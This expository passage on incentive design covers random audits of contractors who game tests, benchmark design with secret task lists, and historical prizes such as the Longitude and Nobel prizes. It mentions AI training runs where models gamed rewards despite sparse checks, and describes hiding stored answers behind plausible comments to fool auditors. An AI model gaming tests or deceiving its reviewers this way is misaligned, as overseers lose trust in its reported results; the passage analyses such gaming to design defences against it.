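An employer who can't afford to check all the work thoroughly can check everything cheaply and a random sample thoroughly. For example, a company might run tests on every program a contractor delivers and have an expert read a random sample of them.

Suppose the contractor gains 10 by gaming the tests, an expert who reads the program detects the gaming 80% of the time, and the penalty is 40. If the company audits a share *q* of the programs, gaming costs the contractor an average of 0.8 × 40 × *q*, or 32*q*. To make this at least as large as the gain, the company must audit at least 10/32 of the programs, or about 31%. In general,

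minimum share to audit = gain from gaming / (chance of detection × penalty)

For a thousand programs that each take an hour to read, the company would spend about 313 hours reading instead of a thousand. Doubling the penalty would halve the reading. The calculation assumes that the contractor cares only about the average result and knows how often the company audits.

Audits also make larger bonuses worthwhile. If audits halve the programmer's average earnings from each unit of gaming, *g* changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) in the earlier table. The best bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the share of the attainable surplus rises from 50% to 80%, before subtracting the cost of the audits.

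The required share is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one thing about the original example.

| Change | Minimum share to audit |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The contractor also has to give back the 10 | 25% |
| The company can collect a penalty of only 12 | 104%, which is impossible |
| The contractor hides the gaming so well that experts detect it only 20% of the time | 125%, which is impossible |
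| Experts also condemn 32% of honest programs | 52% |

The company may be unable to collect the penalty because the contractor has gone bankrupt or the employee has left. It may also be reluctant to impose the penalty, since exposing the gaming would reveal that its own reported results were false. Goodhart made a similar point about authorities that like to show they have met their targets.

A contractor who learns which programs the expert will read can clean up those and game the rest. Even if the choice of programs is secret, he can learn what experts look for. If he adds clear comments and a plausible explanation to a program with stored answers, a hurried expert may approve it. Auditing more programs in the same way won't solve this problem. The fourth row shows that gaming would remain profitable even if the expert read every program.

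The 32% in the last row is the share of already merged human patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study. The maintainers were judging whether code was acceptable, which is harder than judging whether someone cheated, but the example shows what happens when penalties depend on uncertain judgements. An honest contractor would lose 6.7 per program on average, and would either demand higher pay or stop working for the company. Heavy penalties should therefore be reserved for offences that an expert can clearly establish, such as storing answers. If the problem is poor style, it is better to send the work back.

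Sampling without a penalty has much less effect. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using an error-free check on every tenth training step sometimes only delayed the gaming. A wrong answer earned nothing on those steps, but no penalty offset the rewards from gaming on the other nine. Similarly, if a contractor who gets caught loses only the 10 he would have gained, gaming still pays on average unless the company audits every program.

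An evaluator can also keep developers uncertain about what a test will cover. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models a developer who trains an AI system to do well on a benchmark. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve the system at anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it. This can encourage work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might come up. But a developer who is sure that every question will be in English still has no reason to improve the system's Swahili.

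A score based on one random task depends heavily on luck, so an evaluator will want to use several. But the developer learns more from each round about what the evaluator tends to ask. In the model, the upper limit on the resulting harm grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks drawn so far and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 drawn each week, this fraction reaches a half after 50 weeks. Drawing 80 a week would roughly halve the random error in each week's score, but the fraction would reach a half in the thirteenth week. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding kinds of task the benchmark has missed, as well as asking fresh questions of the existing kinds.

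### Prizes

A prize usually goes entirely to the winner, so it creates very strong incentives. By Baker's formula, such strong incentives make sense only if the actions that win the prize are nearly the same as the ones the sponsor wants.

A sponsor who can define success in advance can offer a prize for meeting a fixed criterion. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Entrants could use any method, and the sponsors didn't need to understand it, because they could compare its result with the known longitude of the destination port.

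John Harrison's watch easily met this standard on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. The Board of Longitude, which administered the prize, suspected luck and asked for another trial, which the watch passed in 1764. The Board then paid only half the money, and only after Harrison had explained how the watch worked. The law also required the method to be "practicable and useful" at sea, and a single watch that nobody could copy would not have helped other ships. Harrison felt cheated, with some reason, since he had met the numerical criterion twice, but that criterion covered only accuracy. A sponsor who also wants a design that others can build should say so at the start and make a working copy part of the test.

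Fixed criteria work well when a solution that passes is exactly what the sponsor wanted, as with factoring a particular large number or fitting eleven unit hexagons into a larger hexagon of a stated size. They can also work for a medical goal, such as developing a drug that reduces deaths by a stated amount, if the sponsor pays for an independent trial and can wait for the result. They work badly for finding the best explanation of how sleep affects memory, because anyone who could write a precise criterion for the explanation would already know most of it.

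A panel can reward work that nobody could have specified in advance, but it can also pass over such work. Alfred Nobel's will, signed in 1895, left money for the most important discovery or invention in physics, and no list of criteria written that year would have included relativity. The panel gave Albert Einstein the 1921 prize mainly for his law of the photoelectric effect, and not for relativity, which some of its members still doubted.

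A scientist who thinks the Nobel panel has chosen badly can't take it to court, so the prize depends on the panel's reputation, just as a discretionary bonus depends on the employer's. The panel protects that reputation partly by waiting, often for decades, until other researchers have confirmed a discovery and built on it. This makes it much harder to win with a lucky result or a persuasive paper. But a prize that may come decades later can't fund the research itself, so someone has to pay for the work before anyone knows whether it deserves a prize.
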